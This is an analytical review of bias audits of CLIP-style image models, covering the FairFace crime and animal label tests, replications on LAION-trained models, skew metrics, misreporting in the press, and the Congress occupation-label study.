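Agarwal and colleagues had ViT-L/14 classify 10,000 images from FairFace. Fourteen of the labels combined FairFace's seven races with its two genders. *Mind the Gap* (2022), which repeated the test with a smaller model, gives these labels in forms such as "white male" and "black female". The researchers added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three crime-related ones ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). Three of the non-human labels name apes, and comparing Black people to apes is an old racist insult.

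CLIP assigned each face the one label that matched it best. Any animal label was false, and any crime label was unfounded because a portrait contains no evidence of a crime. The way FairFace's annotators described people therefore affects the error rates for separate groups, but not the overall rates.

CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9 per cent of the images (confidence interval 4.6 to 5.4). The rate was about 14 per cent for Black faces (12.6 to 16.4) and under 8 per cent for every other race. CLIP gave crime labels to 16.5 per cent of men and 9.8 per cent of women. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) later reported a gap in the same direction, with nearly all crime words associated more with men than with women, both in a large public set of web captions and in CLIP.

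The intervals show only how far the rates might move with a different sample of FairFace images. Such variation is unlikely to explain the main result. If each race supplied a seventh of the sample, or about 1,430 faces, the interval for Indian faces, the next-highest group at 7.6 per cent, would be roughly 6 to 9 per cent, well below the interval for Black faces. The intervals don't cover the effects of changing the labels or their wording, which turned out to be much larger than the sampling variation.

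### Results by race

The table gives the percentage of faces in each race category that received a harmful label. The last column is the sum of the other two, since each image has only one label.

| FairFace category | Crime-related label | Non-human label | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 | 30.8 |
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 | 30.4 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 | 32.0 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 | 14.5 |
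| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 | 21.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

Black faces had the fourth-highest rate of crime labels. White faces received these labels about one and a half times as often as Black faces, and the gap of 8.5 percentage points is too large to be due to chance in groups of this size. The half-point difference between White and Indian faces is not meaningful.

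CLIP gave Black, White and Indian faces one of the seven added labels about equally often, in 30 to 32 per cent of cases, but the kind of label differed. Non-human labels make up 47 per cent of the harmful labels on Black faces, compared with 24 per cent on Indian faces and 18 per cent on White faces. A weak "White" label, the possible cause of CLIP's low race scores on White faces, could explain why so many White faces received an added label instead of a race category. It does not explain whether they received an animal label or a crime label, because the score of a race label does not affect which of those two scores higher. The excess of animal labels on Black faces is therefore better evidence of a harmful association than the excess of crime labels on White faces.

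The wording of one crime label may also have raised the White rate. Wolfe and Caliskan found that the plain caption "a photo of a person" matches White faces far better than most others, and "suspicious person" may match them partly because it also contains the word "person". This is a guess, and it doesn't explain the rate for Indian faces, which rarely matched the plain caption but got almost as many crime labels. Counts for each label would have settled the question, but Agarwal and colleagues give only the totals for each kind. It is therefore also unknown how many of the Black faces with a non-human label were called "gorilla" and how many "animal".

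The low rates for East Asian and Southeast Asian faces need similar care. CLIP assigns a face a crime label only when that label scores higher than all fourteen combinations of race and gender. If the caption for a group's own race fits its faces very closely, the crime captions will score lower even when they also fit fairly well. The 1.3 per cent for East Asian faces may therefore reflect a strong match with the "East Asian" label more than a weak link between those faces and crime.

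### Adding the word "child"

Age made a larger difference than gender. About 14 per cent of people aged up to 20 got a non-human label, the highest rate of any age range, and about 18 per cent got a crime label. About 12 per cent of people between 20 and 60 got a crime label. None of the 21 labels mentioned age, so Agarwal and colleagues ran the classification again, adding only the label "child". The next table shows the percentage of faces at each age that received any of the seven harmful labels.

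| Age | Original 21 labels | With "child" added | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3 | 2.3 | 28.0 |
| 3–9 | 35.0 | 4.3 | 30.7 |
| 10–19 | 29.5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| 20–29 | 16.3 | 15.0 | 1.3 |
| 30–39 | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.5 |
| 40–49 | 18.5 | 18.2 | 0.3 |
| 50–59 | 19.1 | 18.6 | 0.5 |
| 60–69 | 16.2 | 15.5 | 0.7 |
| Over 70 | 10.4 | 9.4 | 1.0 |

OpenAI had reported this result in its January 2021 announcement of CLIP, where the rate for people aged up to 20 falls from about 32.3 to 8.7 per cent.

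The drop occurs because CLIP must assign one label from the list, just as adding "teacup" reduced the number of photographs labelled "mug" in the earlier example. Suppose a photograph of a five-year-old girl has a cosine of 0.221 with the caption for "Latino female", 0.224 with "animal" and 0.246 with "child" (invented numbers, with every other label lower). With the original list, CLIP labels the photograph "animal" by a margin of 0.003. Adding "child" changes the label to "child", but the photograph gets the insulting label again if a user leaves that word out. The fourteen descriptions of race and gender may fit young children poorly because captions use words like "male" and "female" more often for adults.

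Adding a label does not change the order of the existing ones, so the harmful rates in this test could only fall or stay the same. Every image that lost its harmful label was therefore relabelled "child". This happened to at least 30.7 per cent of the faces aged three to nine, and 1.3 per cent of those in their twenties. Among teenagers, half of the harmful labels remained, presumably because "child" describes a seventeen-year-old less well than a seven-year-old.

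Agarwal and colleagues published no table by race for the longer list, and none that combines race with age. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the word "child" would have reduced their most quoted number, the 14.4 per cent of Black faces given a non-human label. It would have removed much of that figure if most of those faces belonged to children, and almost none if they belonged to adults. In the model card, OpenAI states that the disparities "could shift" depending on how the classes are constructed, but gives no figures.

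The longer list offered no such alternative for adults, and CLIP still gave a harmful label to between 13 and 19 per cent of people aged 20 to 59. The obvious further test would have been to add "person", which might have changed which race CLIP labelled as criminal most often. It might have helped White faces most, because they match the plain "person" caption much more often, although Wolfe and Caliskan found this with a smaller model and no crime labels on the list. If "person" replaced the crime label on 40 per cent of the White faces that had one, the White rate would fall to about 15 per cent, below the 16.4 per cent for Black faces.

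### The figure for people over 70

According to the text of the follow-up paper, no one over 70 received a crime label. Its table lists 10.4 per cent of this age group as receiving a crime or non-human label. Both can be true only if everyone in that 10.4 per cent received a non-human label.

That would be a striking result, since it is twice the average non-human rate of 4.9 per cent. For ages 20 to 60, subtracting the crime-label rate of about 12 per cent from the combined rates leaves roughly 2 to 7 per cent for animal labels. CLIP would then have stopped labelling old people as criminals at about age 70 and begun to label more of them as animals. Agarwal and colleagues don't mention this pattern, though they single out the similar one for young people.

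An error in the text, or a figure left over from an earlier run, seems more likely. The crime figures are also inconsistent elsewhere. The seven crime rates by race average 14.6 per cent, but the rates for men and women, 16.5 and 9.8, average 13.2. About 70 per cent of the sample would have to be male to reconcile them. This discrepancy is small and doesn't affect the comparison between races, but the 0 per cent figure is not reliable evidence that CLIP doesn't apply crime labels to old people.

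### One list, one wording

These 21 labels are not ones that people would normally choose for sorting photographs. A third of them are insults, and the rest name only race and gender. The list has no labels such as "teacher", "friend" or "smiling woman" that CLIP could assign instead of "thief". The rates therefore measure how often CLIP assigns an insult when the only other options are labels for race and gender. The rate of insulting labels in a real application could be far lower, or it could be higher if the designers chose a list like the shoplifting one in the CLIP paper.

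The rates also depend on the number of labels of each kind, and the list had three crime labels and four non-human ones. Adding "robber" and "burglar" could have raised the rate of crime labels but not lowered it. So even though CLIP chose crime labels about three times as often as non-human ones, it may not link people with crime more strongly than with animals. Comparisons between groups are more reliable because CLIP chose from the same list for every face, but they still depend on how well each group's own label fits.

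Agarwal and colleagues counted only the top label and did not report its margin over the others. In a list of 21, a label can win with a probability of 5 per cent if the others are close behind. A "thief" that narrowly beats "white male" therefore counts the same as one that wins by a wide margin. An application that ignored labels below some level of confidence might discard most of the narrow wins and keep the clear ones. The follow-up paper also doesn't print the captions that contained the labels, whereas *Mind the Gap* does.

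CLIP may have assigned some of the crime labels because of the format of the picture more than the person in it. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) compared photographs of people with copies in which the researchers had drawn a circle around the person. The circle clearly raised the rate of criminal labels in every Vision Transformer version of the model. The researchers suggest that this happened because the training data contained police footage and missing-person notices in which someone had marked a face. FairFace's pictures have no circles, but they are tight crops of single faces, much like the photographs that accompany crime reports. If this format raised the rate of crime labels, it probably did so for every race, so it would explain the high rates better than the differences between races.

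FairFace's labels are another source of error. The crowdworkers' mistakes would tend to make differences between groups look smaller than they are, but a stereotype shared by the crowdworkers and CLIP could make them look larger. For example, if crowdworkers were more likely to label a face with a hard expression male, and CLIP were more likely to label it criminal, the measured gap between men and women would be too large.

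Most of these objections would not surprise the developers, who call the tests "exploratory" and "preliminary" and say the experiments "are not comprehensive" and "are intended to spark inquiry". Their main conclusion is that class design strongly affects which harms appear, so users need to be taught how to choose labels. The "child" test is strong evidence for this conclusion because it changed one word and held everything else fixed. The claim that CLIP denigrates Black people in particular is based on a single list of labels, though the measured gap is wide. OpenAI adds in the model card that it ran such tests to reveal risks and does not endorse the tasks.

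### How others reported the experiment

The technology site VentureBeat covered the follow-up paper in August 2021. It reported the non-human rates, the figures for men and women and those for young people, along with the doubtful 0 per cent for the over-70s, but left out the crime rates by race and the "child" test. It also warned that biased shop cameras could misidentify darker-skinned faces more often and lead to false arrests. That is a reasonable worry about such systems in general, but the omitted crime rates don't follow skin colour, since White and Indian faces are together at the top and East Asian faces are at the bottom.

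The trade publication Biometric Update then retold VentureBeat's story and lost the main finding. Its article, *Bias found in new OpenAI computer vision model*, reported that CLIP gave 4.9 per cent of the images a non-human label and that "of this figure, roughly 14 percent referred to images of Black people". This confuses the error rate among Black faces with their share of all the errors, which was about 41 per cent. In a set balanced over seven races, each race makes up 14.3 per cent of the images, so a share of 14 per cent would mean no racial disparity. The article's opening sentence mentions bias by gender and age, but not by race.

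*Multimodal datasets* (2021), a critique of a public image collection that its makers had filtered with CLIP, misreports the same number. It puts the chance that CLIP gave a Black face any of the seven added labels, including "thief" and "criminal", at 14 per cent. That figure covers only the four non-human labels, and the figure for all seven is 30.8 per cent. The critique therefore understates the problem. It also does not mention that the total was almost the same for White and Indian faces.

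Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, introduce their audit of CLIP-style models by stating that CLIP "has misclassified Black faces as 'gorilla' or 'thief'", citing Agarwal and colleagues. CLIP did give some Black faces crime labels, and it may well have given some these exact two labels. But readers will take the sentence to mean that CLIP applied "thief" especially to Black people, when White faces were about 1.5 times as likely as Black faces to get a crime label. Al Sahili and colleagues also describe FairFace's race categories as self-identified, which would make the group rates look more reliable than they are.

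The mistake is understandable, since a stereotype in the United States links Black people with crime, and a list that includes both crime labels and apes can lead readers to assume that the same group received both. A false crime label may also do more damage to someone whom police and shop guards already watch more closely, but the experiment only counted labels and did not measure their consequences.

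The finding reached a wider public in 2022, when the Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), a yearly survey of the field, gave CLIP's biases their own section, beginning with denigration harm. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the follow-up paper, had by then moved from OpenAI to the AI Index. Fortune (2022) correctly quoted the report's rates of 14 per cent for Black faces and 7.6 per cent for Indian faces, the next highest. An account of the report published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the rate for Black faces as "over twice the rate of any other race", but 14.4 is only 1.9 times 7.6.

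Other papers summarise the experiment accurately. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) links Black faces with the non-human labels and men with the crime labels. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) mentions only the higher rate of non-human labels on Black faces.

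## The animal and crime test repeated on other models

Agarwal and colleagues tested a single OpenAI model, so their results could not show whether other models would make the same mistakes. Researchers have since tried the same harmful labels on models trained on public data. Much of that data comes from LAION, a non-profit organisation that collected images and captions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its LAION-400M set has 400 million image-text pairs, and LAION-2B-en has about 2.3 billion. The open-source project OpenCLIP distributes CLIP-style models trained on each set, some with identical architectures, so researchers can check whether models assign the harmful labels more or less often when the dataset grows.

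Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, repeated the test on three versions of ViT-L/14. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, extended the comparison to 14 models, including smaller ones. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, tested models trained on their own collection of web images. Al Sahili and colleagues compared six models to separate the effects of encoder size, dataset size and data source.

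| Study | Models | Photographs | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, 2021 | OpenAI's ViT-L/14 | 10,000 from FairFace | 14 for race and gender, 7 harmful | 4.9% non-human, about 14% crime |
| Birhane and colleagues, 2023 | ViT-L/14 trained on WIT, LAION-400M or LAION-2B-en | 597 CFD portraits | "human being", 7 harmful | 81 to 91% harmful |
| Birhane and colleagues, 2024 | 14 from OpenCLIP | 597 CFD portraits | "human being", 7 harmful | With more data, "criminal" rises in ViT-L/14 and mostly falls in smaller models |
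| Gadre and colleagues, 2023 | Trained on DataComp sets | FairFace | Race and gender, plus harmful labels | Non-human labels on one or two faces in a thousand at most |
| Al Sahili and colleagues, 2025 | 2 from OpenAI, 4 from OpenCLIP | 10,954 from FairFace, 4,934 from PATA | Crime and non-human captions, among others | 3 to 13% crime, 0 to 1% non-human |

### One model, rates from 5 to 87 per cent

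Three of these studies tested OpenAI's ViT-L/14, with very different results. In the developers' test, about 20 per cent of FairFace images got one of the seven harmful labels. On the Chicago Face Database (CFD), the studio portraits that Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan blended in their hypodescent experiment, the figure was 86.6 per cent. Al Sahili and colleagues got 13 per cent on FairFace, almost all of it crime labels, and 5 per cent on PATA, a set of photographs of people in 24 kinds of scene, such as offices and laboratories. They fed the model larger images than usual and may have used its higher-resolution version, but the training data was OpenAI's in every case, so the differences must come mainly from the labels and the photographs.

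The change of labels probably accounts for most of the jump to 86.6 per cent. Birhane and colleagues replaced the developers' fourteen race and gender labels with a single harmless one, "human being", though they describe their experiment as a replication. A classifier that picked among the eight labels at random would choose a harmful one 87.5 per cent of the time, about as often as CLIP did.

"Human being" is also an unusual caption, since people describing a photograph tend to write "man", "woman" or "person". OpenAI's model assigned the label "suspicious person" especially often, perhaps again because of the word "person". This guess fits research mentioned in Birhane and colleagues' 2024 paper, which found that CLIP-style models treat a caption much like an unordered bag of words. Both papers acknowledge that a synonym for "human being", a different set of labels or a smaller model could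 reverse the results.

The portraits may have raised the rates too. Birhane and colleagues consider the CFD an easy test because nothing distracts from the face, and everyone wears the same grey T-shirt. But this uniformity also makes the portraits look rather like police booking photographs, so their format may invite crime labels even more than FairFace's tight crops do. None of these studies ran the eight labels on FairFace or the 21 labels on the CFD, so we can't tell exactly how much of the increase each cause produced.

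Al Sahili and colleagues show the effect of the photographs more clearly, because they tested the same captions on two sets, FairFace and PATA. Both OpenAI models gave more crime labels on FairFace than on PATA, while all four LAION-trained models gave more on PATA. On FairFace, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 used crime labels about four times as often as the version trained on LAION-400M (13 per cent against 3). On PATA it used them less often (5 per cent against 8). Which of these two models gives fewer false crime labels therefore depends on the photographs used in the test.

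### Animal labels almost disappear

None of the four later studies reproduced the developers' best-known result, the animal labels on 14 per cent of Black faces. In the 2024 comparison on CFD portraits, the probabilities of "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan" were close to zero for every model. According to the abstract, the larger dataset reduced the ape labels, but the biggest change in any group was under two percentage points. One sentence in the paper also claims that the models put the portraits in non-human classes, which contradicts the paper's own numbers.

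The CFD has no young children, and children got many of the animal labels in the developers' test. The absence of children cannot explain the results of Al Sahili and colleagues, who used FairFace, which includes children, and found that all six models gave non-human labels to at most 1 per cent of faces. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14 the rate rounds to zero, so it is below 0.5 per cent. FairFace is balanced over seven races, so even if all of that model's non-human labels had gone to Black faces, fewer than 3.5 per cent of Black faces would have had one, far below the developers' figure.

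The choice of captions is the most likely reason. Al Sahili and colleagues describe their test as a comparison of crime captions with non-human ones, but the two percentages add up to at most 13%, so the test must have included other captions, which their description of the method does not name. If these captions fitted the faces better than the developers' fourteen race and gender labels had, the model would have chosen them instead of the animal labels, as CLIP probably did with "child" for many young faces in the developers' own test.

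Gadre and colleagues kept race and gender labels in the test, and their models still assigned almost no non-human labels. The training data may have helped. They took 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl after automatic filters had removed about 19 per cent of what they downloaded, targeting sexually explicit pictures and captions with obscene or threatening language. To protect people's privacy, they also blurred the faces that a face detector found. Their models were therefore trained on few clear faces from this pool, and probably few captions that compared people to apes.

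In the same tests, however, a DataComp model labelled 20.7 per cent of Black men, 19.3 per cent of East Asian men and 17 per cent of Southeast Asian men as female. OpenAI's CLIP had been at least 95 per cent accurate on gender for every racial group in FairFace. Face blurring in the training data is an obvious possible cause, since a model can hardly learn to classify faces it has not seen. Gadre and colleagues report that blurring had little effect on performance, but most of their 38 test sets have nothing to do with faces. They also found that adding outside datasets without further processing could increase the risk of misclassifying people. If blurring were the main problem, those added images should have helped.

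### "Criminal" in large and small models

The dispute over dataset size began with crime labels. The next table shows the percentage of faces for which ViT-L/14 ranked each label first in the 2023 results.

| Training data | "Human being", all faces | "Criminal", Black men | "Criminal", Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIT (OpenAI) | 13.4 | 20.4 | 22.1 |
| LAION-400M | 18.6 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| LAION-2B-en | 9.4 | 77.4 | 41.3 |

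Training on LAION-2B-en instead of LAION-400M halved the share of faces labelled "human being", doubled the share of Black women labelled "criminal" and raised the share for Black men more than fivefold. Accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 73.9 to 75.4 per cent. Birhane and colleagues concluded that larger datasets make such models more harmful to Black people, and that developers miss this because they judge progress by accuracy.

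The 2024 paper gives the "criminal" rates for everyone in the CFD and for two smaller architectures. Each cell below shows the rate with LAION-400M, then with LAION-2B-en.

| Group (number of portraits) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men (93) | 89.0 → 49.5 | 99.5 → 79.6 | 12.4 → 77.4 |
| Latino men (52) | 84.1 → 38.5 | 98.1 → 51.0 | 1.9 → 71.2 |
| White men (93) | 62.6 → 26.9 | 89.2 → 33.3 | 8.1 → 61.3 |
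| Asian men (52) | 41.8 → 9.6 | 88.9 → 9.6 | 0.0 → 28.8 |
| Black women (104) | 43.8 → 32.7 | 81.5 → 8.2 | 21.2 → 41.3 |
| Latina women (56) | 20.5 → 14.3 | 16.1 → 0.9 | 3.6 → 39.3 |
| White women (90) | 12.8 → 21.1 | 9.4 → 0.6 | 2.2 → 23.3 |
| Asian women (57) | 7.5 → 1.8 | 10.5 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 7.0 |

With more training data, the rate rose for every group in ViT-L/14. In the two smaller models, it fell for every group except White women in ViT-B/16. Another chart in the paper shows smaller falls for men, and a rise of 9.6 points for Black women in ViT-B/16, where the figures above show a fall of 11. The charts may average different snapshots of the models, but both show the rate falling for men in the smaller models, unlike in ViT-L/14. Both smaller models also chose "human being" more often for every group when trained on more data.

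The abstract reports that the probability of a "criminal" label for Black and Latino men in the large model rose "by 65% and 69%", which are percentage points. The relative increases are much larger. Among Latino men, the number of portraits given the label rose from 1 to 37 out of 52.

For men, though, the new "criminal" labels mostly replaced "suspicious person". In the chart that covers all eight labels, the share of Black men whom ViT-L/14 labelled "criminal" rose by 63 points, while the share labelled "suspicious person" fell by 65 and the share labelled "human being" rose by 1. The pattern was similar for Latino and White men. A Black man in the CFD was therefore about as likely to get a harmful label from the model trained on LAION-400M as from the one trained on LAION-2B-en. "Criminal" is arguably the worse label, since it means that the person has committed a crime, not just that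 he might have.

It doesn't take much to turn one into the other. Averaged over Black men, the probability of "criminal" rose from 0.22 to 0.65 in the 2023 results. With the scale factor at 100, a face at those average values requires the "criminal" caption to gain on the other captions by only

Δ = (1/100) · log [ (0.65/0.35) / (0.22/0.78) ] ≈ 0.019

on a scale from −1 to 1. This is a rough figure, because an average of probabilities does not correspond exactly to any one face. But it shows that a fivefold increase in a label can come from a slight rearrangement of two captions with similar meanings.

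In ViT-L/14, the larger dataset reduced the rate of the harmless label "human being" by 15 points for Black women, 41 for Latina women and 56 for White women. It raised the rate by 50 points for Asian men and 11 for Asian women. Weighting these changes by the number of portraits reproduces the overall fall from 18.6 to 9.4 per cent, which the 2023 abstract presents alongside the figures for Black faces. White women account for nearly all of that fall. If the rate for White women had stayed the same, the overall rate would have dropped by less than one point.

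The differences between races are more consistent. In all twelve comparisons, which cover men and women separately for each architecture and dataset, the model labelled Black faces "criminal" more often than White faces of the same gender. The gap among men in ViT-L/14 with LAION-400M is only about four faces in 93. In the developers' test, White faces had the higher rate.

The change of labels may explain the reversal. Birhane and colleagues had no race labels, so a weak "White" label could not raise the rate for White faces, and every face had the same eight alternatives. Their list is therefore better than the developers' for comparing groups, but worse for estimating how often harm occurs. The list is still not quite neutral, because "human being" may fit White faces better than others, as Wolfe and Caliskan found for "person". Part of the gap could then reflect whom the captions describe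 as an ordinary human, more than any association with crime.

Birhane and colleagues also mention a preliminary finding that the "criminal" scores of some faces were highly correlated with the ratio of face width to height and with the prominence of the cheekbones. They warn against drawing conclusions about the people themselves, since the idea that criminals can be recognised by the shape of their faces is a discredited nineteenth-century theory. If the correlation holds in a proper test, facial proportions might account for some of the differences in scores between groups.

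### Rates and gaps can move in opposite directions

Al Sahili and colleagues measured the inequality between groups separately from the number of harmful labels. If a share p(A) of group A and a share p(B) of group B get a crime label, their measure, called Max Skew, is equivalent to

S(A, B) = max(p(A), p(B)) / min(p(A), p(B)) − 1

A skew of 0 means equal rates, and a skew of 1 means one group gets the label twice as often as the other. For race, they average the skews of all pairs of groups. The table shows their results for crime labels.

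| Encoder and training data | FairFace: rate | Gender skew | Race skew | PATA: rate | Gender skew | Race skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, WIT | 8% | 1.19 | 1.81 | 3% | 1.09 | 3.59 |
| ViT-L/14, WIT | 13% | 0.23 | 5.28 | 5% | 0.20 | 1.54 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 6% | 0.45 | 1.64 | 8% | 1.86 | 0.69 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 5% | 1.07 | 1.30 | 7% | 1.98 | 1.34 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 3% | 2.18 | 2.76 | 8% | 3.10 | 2.18 |
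| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 3% | 2.65 | 4.02 | 7% | 1.24 | 4.64 |

When the LAION dataset grew, the rate of crime labels stayed level or fell by a point, but the skew rose in six of eight comparisons. Among the LAION models, a larger encoder increased the skew in seven of eight comparisons. Among the OpenAI models, a larger encoder sharply reduced the gender skew, while the race skew nearly tripled on FairFace and fell by more than half on PATA. Replacing OpenAI's data with LAION-400M raised the gender skew in three of four cases and lowered the race skew in three of four, although the abstract states the opposite for both. The discussion also gives the large LAION-2B model the highest crime rate, but on FairFace its 3 per cent is tied for the lowest.

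A few faces in one group with a low rate can change the race skew a lot, because the formula divides by the smaller rate in each pair. The formula gives about 4.5 for the crime rates in the developers' own test. Three quarters of that total comes from the six pairs that include East Asian faces, of which only 1.3 per cent got a crime label. Without those pairs, the average would be 1.5. The skew also doesn't show which group is worse off, so the rise from 2.76 to 4.02 does not mean that the larger dataset made the model more biased against Black people.

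A low skew does not guarantee safety either. Al Sahili and colleagues tried three existing methods for reducing bias, one of which, Bias Prompts, removes the directions linked to gender or race from the text embeddings. On FairFace, it lowered the gender skew of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 from 1.19 to 0.11 but raised the share of faces given a crime label from 8 to 28 per cent. For ViT-L/14, the race skew fell from 5.28 to 0.98, while the share given a crime label rose from 13 to 30 per cent. The method made the groups more equal by mislabelling many more people. The other two methods, which the researchers applied only to the LAION models, changed the share of FairFace images given a crime label by less than four percentage points and had mixed effects on the skew.

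The CFD results are similarly mixed. In ViT-B/32, the larger dataset cut the "criminal" rate by 20 points for Black men and 56 points for White men, so the gap between them grew from 10 points to 46. The earlier gap was small because the model trained on LAION-400M labelled nearly every man a criminal. The gap among men grew from 4 points to 16 in ViT-L/14 and shrank slightly in ViT-B/16. The gap between Black and White women narrowed in all three models, though by only one point in ViT-L/14. The larger dataset therefore looks better or worse depending on the model, the gender and whether one counts mislabelled people or compares groups.

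### Does more data make it worse?

The 2024 results do not support the general claim that larger training sets make a model more likely to classify people of colour as criminals. The Mozilla Foundation's *New research scaling generative AI datasets disproportionately scales racist outputs* (2024) made that claim, and its headline left out the size of the model. Birhane and colleagues state in the abstract that the smaller models showed the opposite trend, but their conclusion again describes misclassification that gets worse with dataset size. The results do support a narrower finding about one pair of models. With these eight labels, OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B-en assigned the label "criminal" far more often than the one trained on LAION-400M.

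The evidence is narrower than the total of 14 models suggests, because several are snapshots of the same training run taken one pass through the data apart, and only ViT-L/14 represents the larger encoders. Nobody in these studies trained the same model twice on the same data to see how much the labels vary by chance. That variation might be considerable, since a shift of about 0.02 in cosine similarity can change the ranking of "criminal" and "suspicious person".

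The models in each pair also differ in how long they were trained. Those trained on LAION-400M went through the dataset 32 times, which makes about 13 billion training examples. The LAION-2B-en models saw 32 or 34 billion, according to their file names, or about two and a half times as many. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the number of passes and the batch size probably influenced their results. Longer training cannot alone explain those results, because the small models were also trained for longer and mostly improved, but its effect could depend on model size, as could the effect of the data.

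LAION also filtered the larger dataset less strictly. It used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to measure the cosine similarity between each image and its caption, and kept only pairs above a threshold. It lowered that threshold from 0.30 for LAION-400M to 0.28 for the later set, which therefore includes pairs that match less well. The later set's captions might also be more hateful. In their 2023 paper, Birhane and colleagues ran an automatic hate-speech detector over 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. It flagged 0.298 per cent of the first sample and 0.344 per cent of the second as hateful, targeted or aggressive.

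With samples that large the increase is real, but it amounts to roughly one more flagged caption in 2,000. The detector also makes mistakes. One caption that scored above the threshold was a joke urging a man to burn his trousers. A rise this small seems unlikely to have caused a fivefold increase in the label "criminal", especially since both small models trained on the same captions and used the label less for Black men. A large encoder may still pick up rare associations that a small one misses. That would fit the gap between the architectures, but no one has shown that the flagged captions are responsible.

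Other evidence suggests that scale affects bias. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied how people's character is judged from their faces. They found that the larger a CLIP-style model's dataset, the more closely the structure of its facial impressions resembled that of humans. A model could come to resemble humans in this way without using crime labels more often. It might instead spread them more unevenly, as the skews that Al Sahili and colleagues found suggest, though their comparison relies on some of the same OpenCLIP models and so has the same problem of unequal training.

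A fair test would change only the amount of data. Gadre and colleagues have already trained models this way for a different purpose. They took random subsets of various sizes from a pool of 1.28 billion pairs and trained the same architecture on each for the same number of examples. Training on a random quarter of the pool gave 44.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, slightly below the 45.9 per cent for the whole pool. Training on only the 30 per cent of pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored highest raised accuracy to 57.8 per cent. For accuracy, the choice of data mattered much more than the amount. Testing these models with the crime labels on clear portraits would show whether the same is true of bias, although the blurred faces in the pool would limit how far the result applies to LAION.

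## Occupation and appearance labels for members of Congress

Most labels that people want from image software, such as "brown hair" or "executive", are harmless and often true, unlike the animal and crime labels in the face tests. Software can still be biased if it gives different true labels to different groups of people. Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in three commercial labelling services in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (2020), using photographs of American politicians. Radford and colleagues then adapted the study for CLIP.

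### Labels from Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Schwemmer and colleagues used official portraits of the 115th Congress (2017–2019). The members all have the same job, wear business clothes and face the camera, so the men's and women's pictures differ less than most photographs do. The researchers focused on Google Cloud Vision, which returns a few labels for each picture. After adjusting for party, race and age, they found that women's portraits got about 5.3 labels for physical traits, compared with 1.8 for men's. Men's portraits got 4.7 occupation labels, compared with 3 for women's.

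Google's service applied the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and almost none of the men, but the researchers found that women were only 1.1 times as likely to have visible hair. "Television presenter" was the only occupation it assigned to women more often than to men. Amazon's service labelled women "girl" and "kid", although everyone in the set was at least 34. Microsoft's service returned "cake" and "kitchen" for portraits of women that contained neither.

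Crowdworkers who checked Google's labels on pictures that the same politicians had posted on Twitter mostly agreed with them. Schwemmer and colleagues therefore argue that labels can be "correct and biased at the same time". Their criterion is conditional demographic parity, which requires a label to be equally common for both genders among pictures with the same content:

P(label | content, woman) = P(label | content, man)

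The gap in "hairstyle" violates this rule, but a gap in "long hair" or "necktie" does not, because no congressman in the set had long hair and no congresswoman wore a necktie.

### CLIP's labels for the politicians

Radford and colleagues ran three experiments on pictures of members of Congress. In the first, CLIP identified everyone's gender correctly. They attributed the slight improvement over its FairFace result to the clear, well-centred photographs. In the second, they gave it a list of 300 occupations. In the third, they gave it a list combining all the labels that the Google, Amazon and Microsoft services had returned for the pictures.

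In the second and third experiments, the developers counted every label whose softmax probability reached a cut-off, so a picture could have several labels or none. They tried cut-offs of 4 and 0.5 per cent.

| Label set | Cut-off | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 occupations | 4% | "lawmaker", "legislator", "congressman" | the same three |
| 300 occupations | 0.5% | "nanny" and "housekeeper" begin to appear | "prisoner" and "mobster" begin to appear |
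| Pooled labels | 4% | more often "brown hair", "blonde", "blond", "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader", "judge" | more often "executive", "doctor" |
| Pooled labels | 0.5% | appearance words still mostly for women | more often "suit", "tie", "necktie" |

The four occupations in the third row are the only ones that CLIP attached more often to women. Three of them name much the same job, so they amount to one finding, which matches Google's label "television presenter". The fourth, "judge", does not fit the idea that women get lower-status labels.

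CLIP agreed with the commercial services partly because the study let it use only labels that at least one of them had already applied to the pictures. Google's labels included "black hair" and "brown hair" but not "bald" or "short hair", which would have suited many of the men. Unless Amazon or Microsoft supplied such labels, CLIP had few ways to describe a man's hair.

### Ranking labels by chi-squared

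To find the most gendered labels in the pooled list, Radford and colleagues used a chi-squared test, as Schwemmer and colleagues had. For each label, the test takes four counts: women with the label, women without it, men with it and men without it. It compares each observed count O with the count E that one would expect if gender made no difference:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

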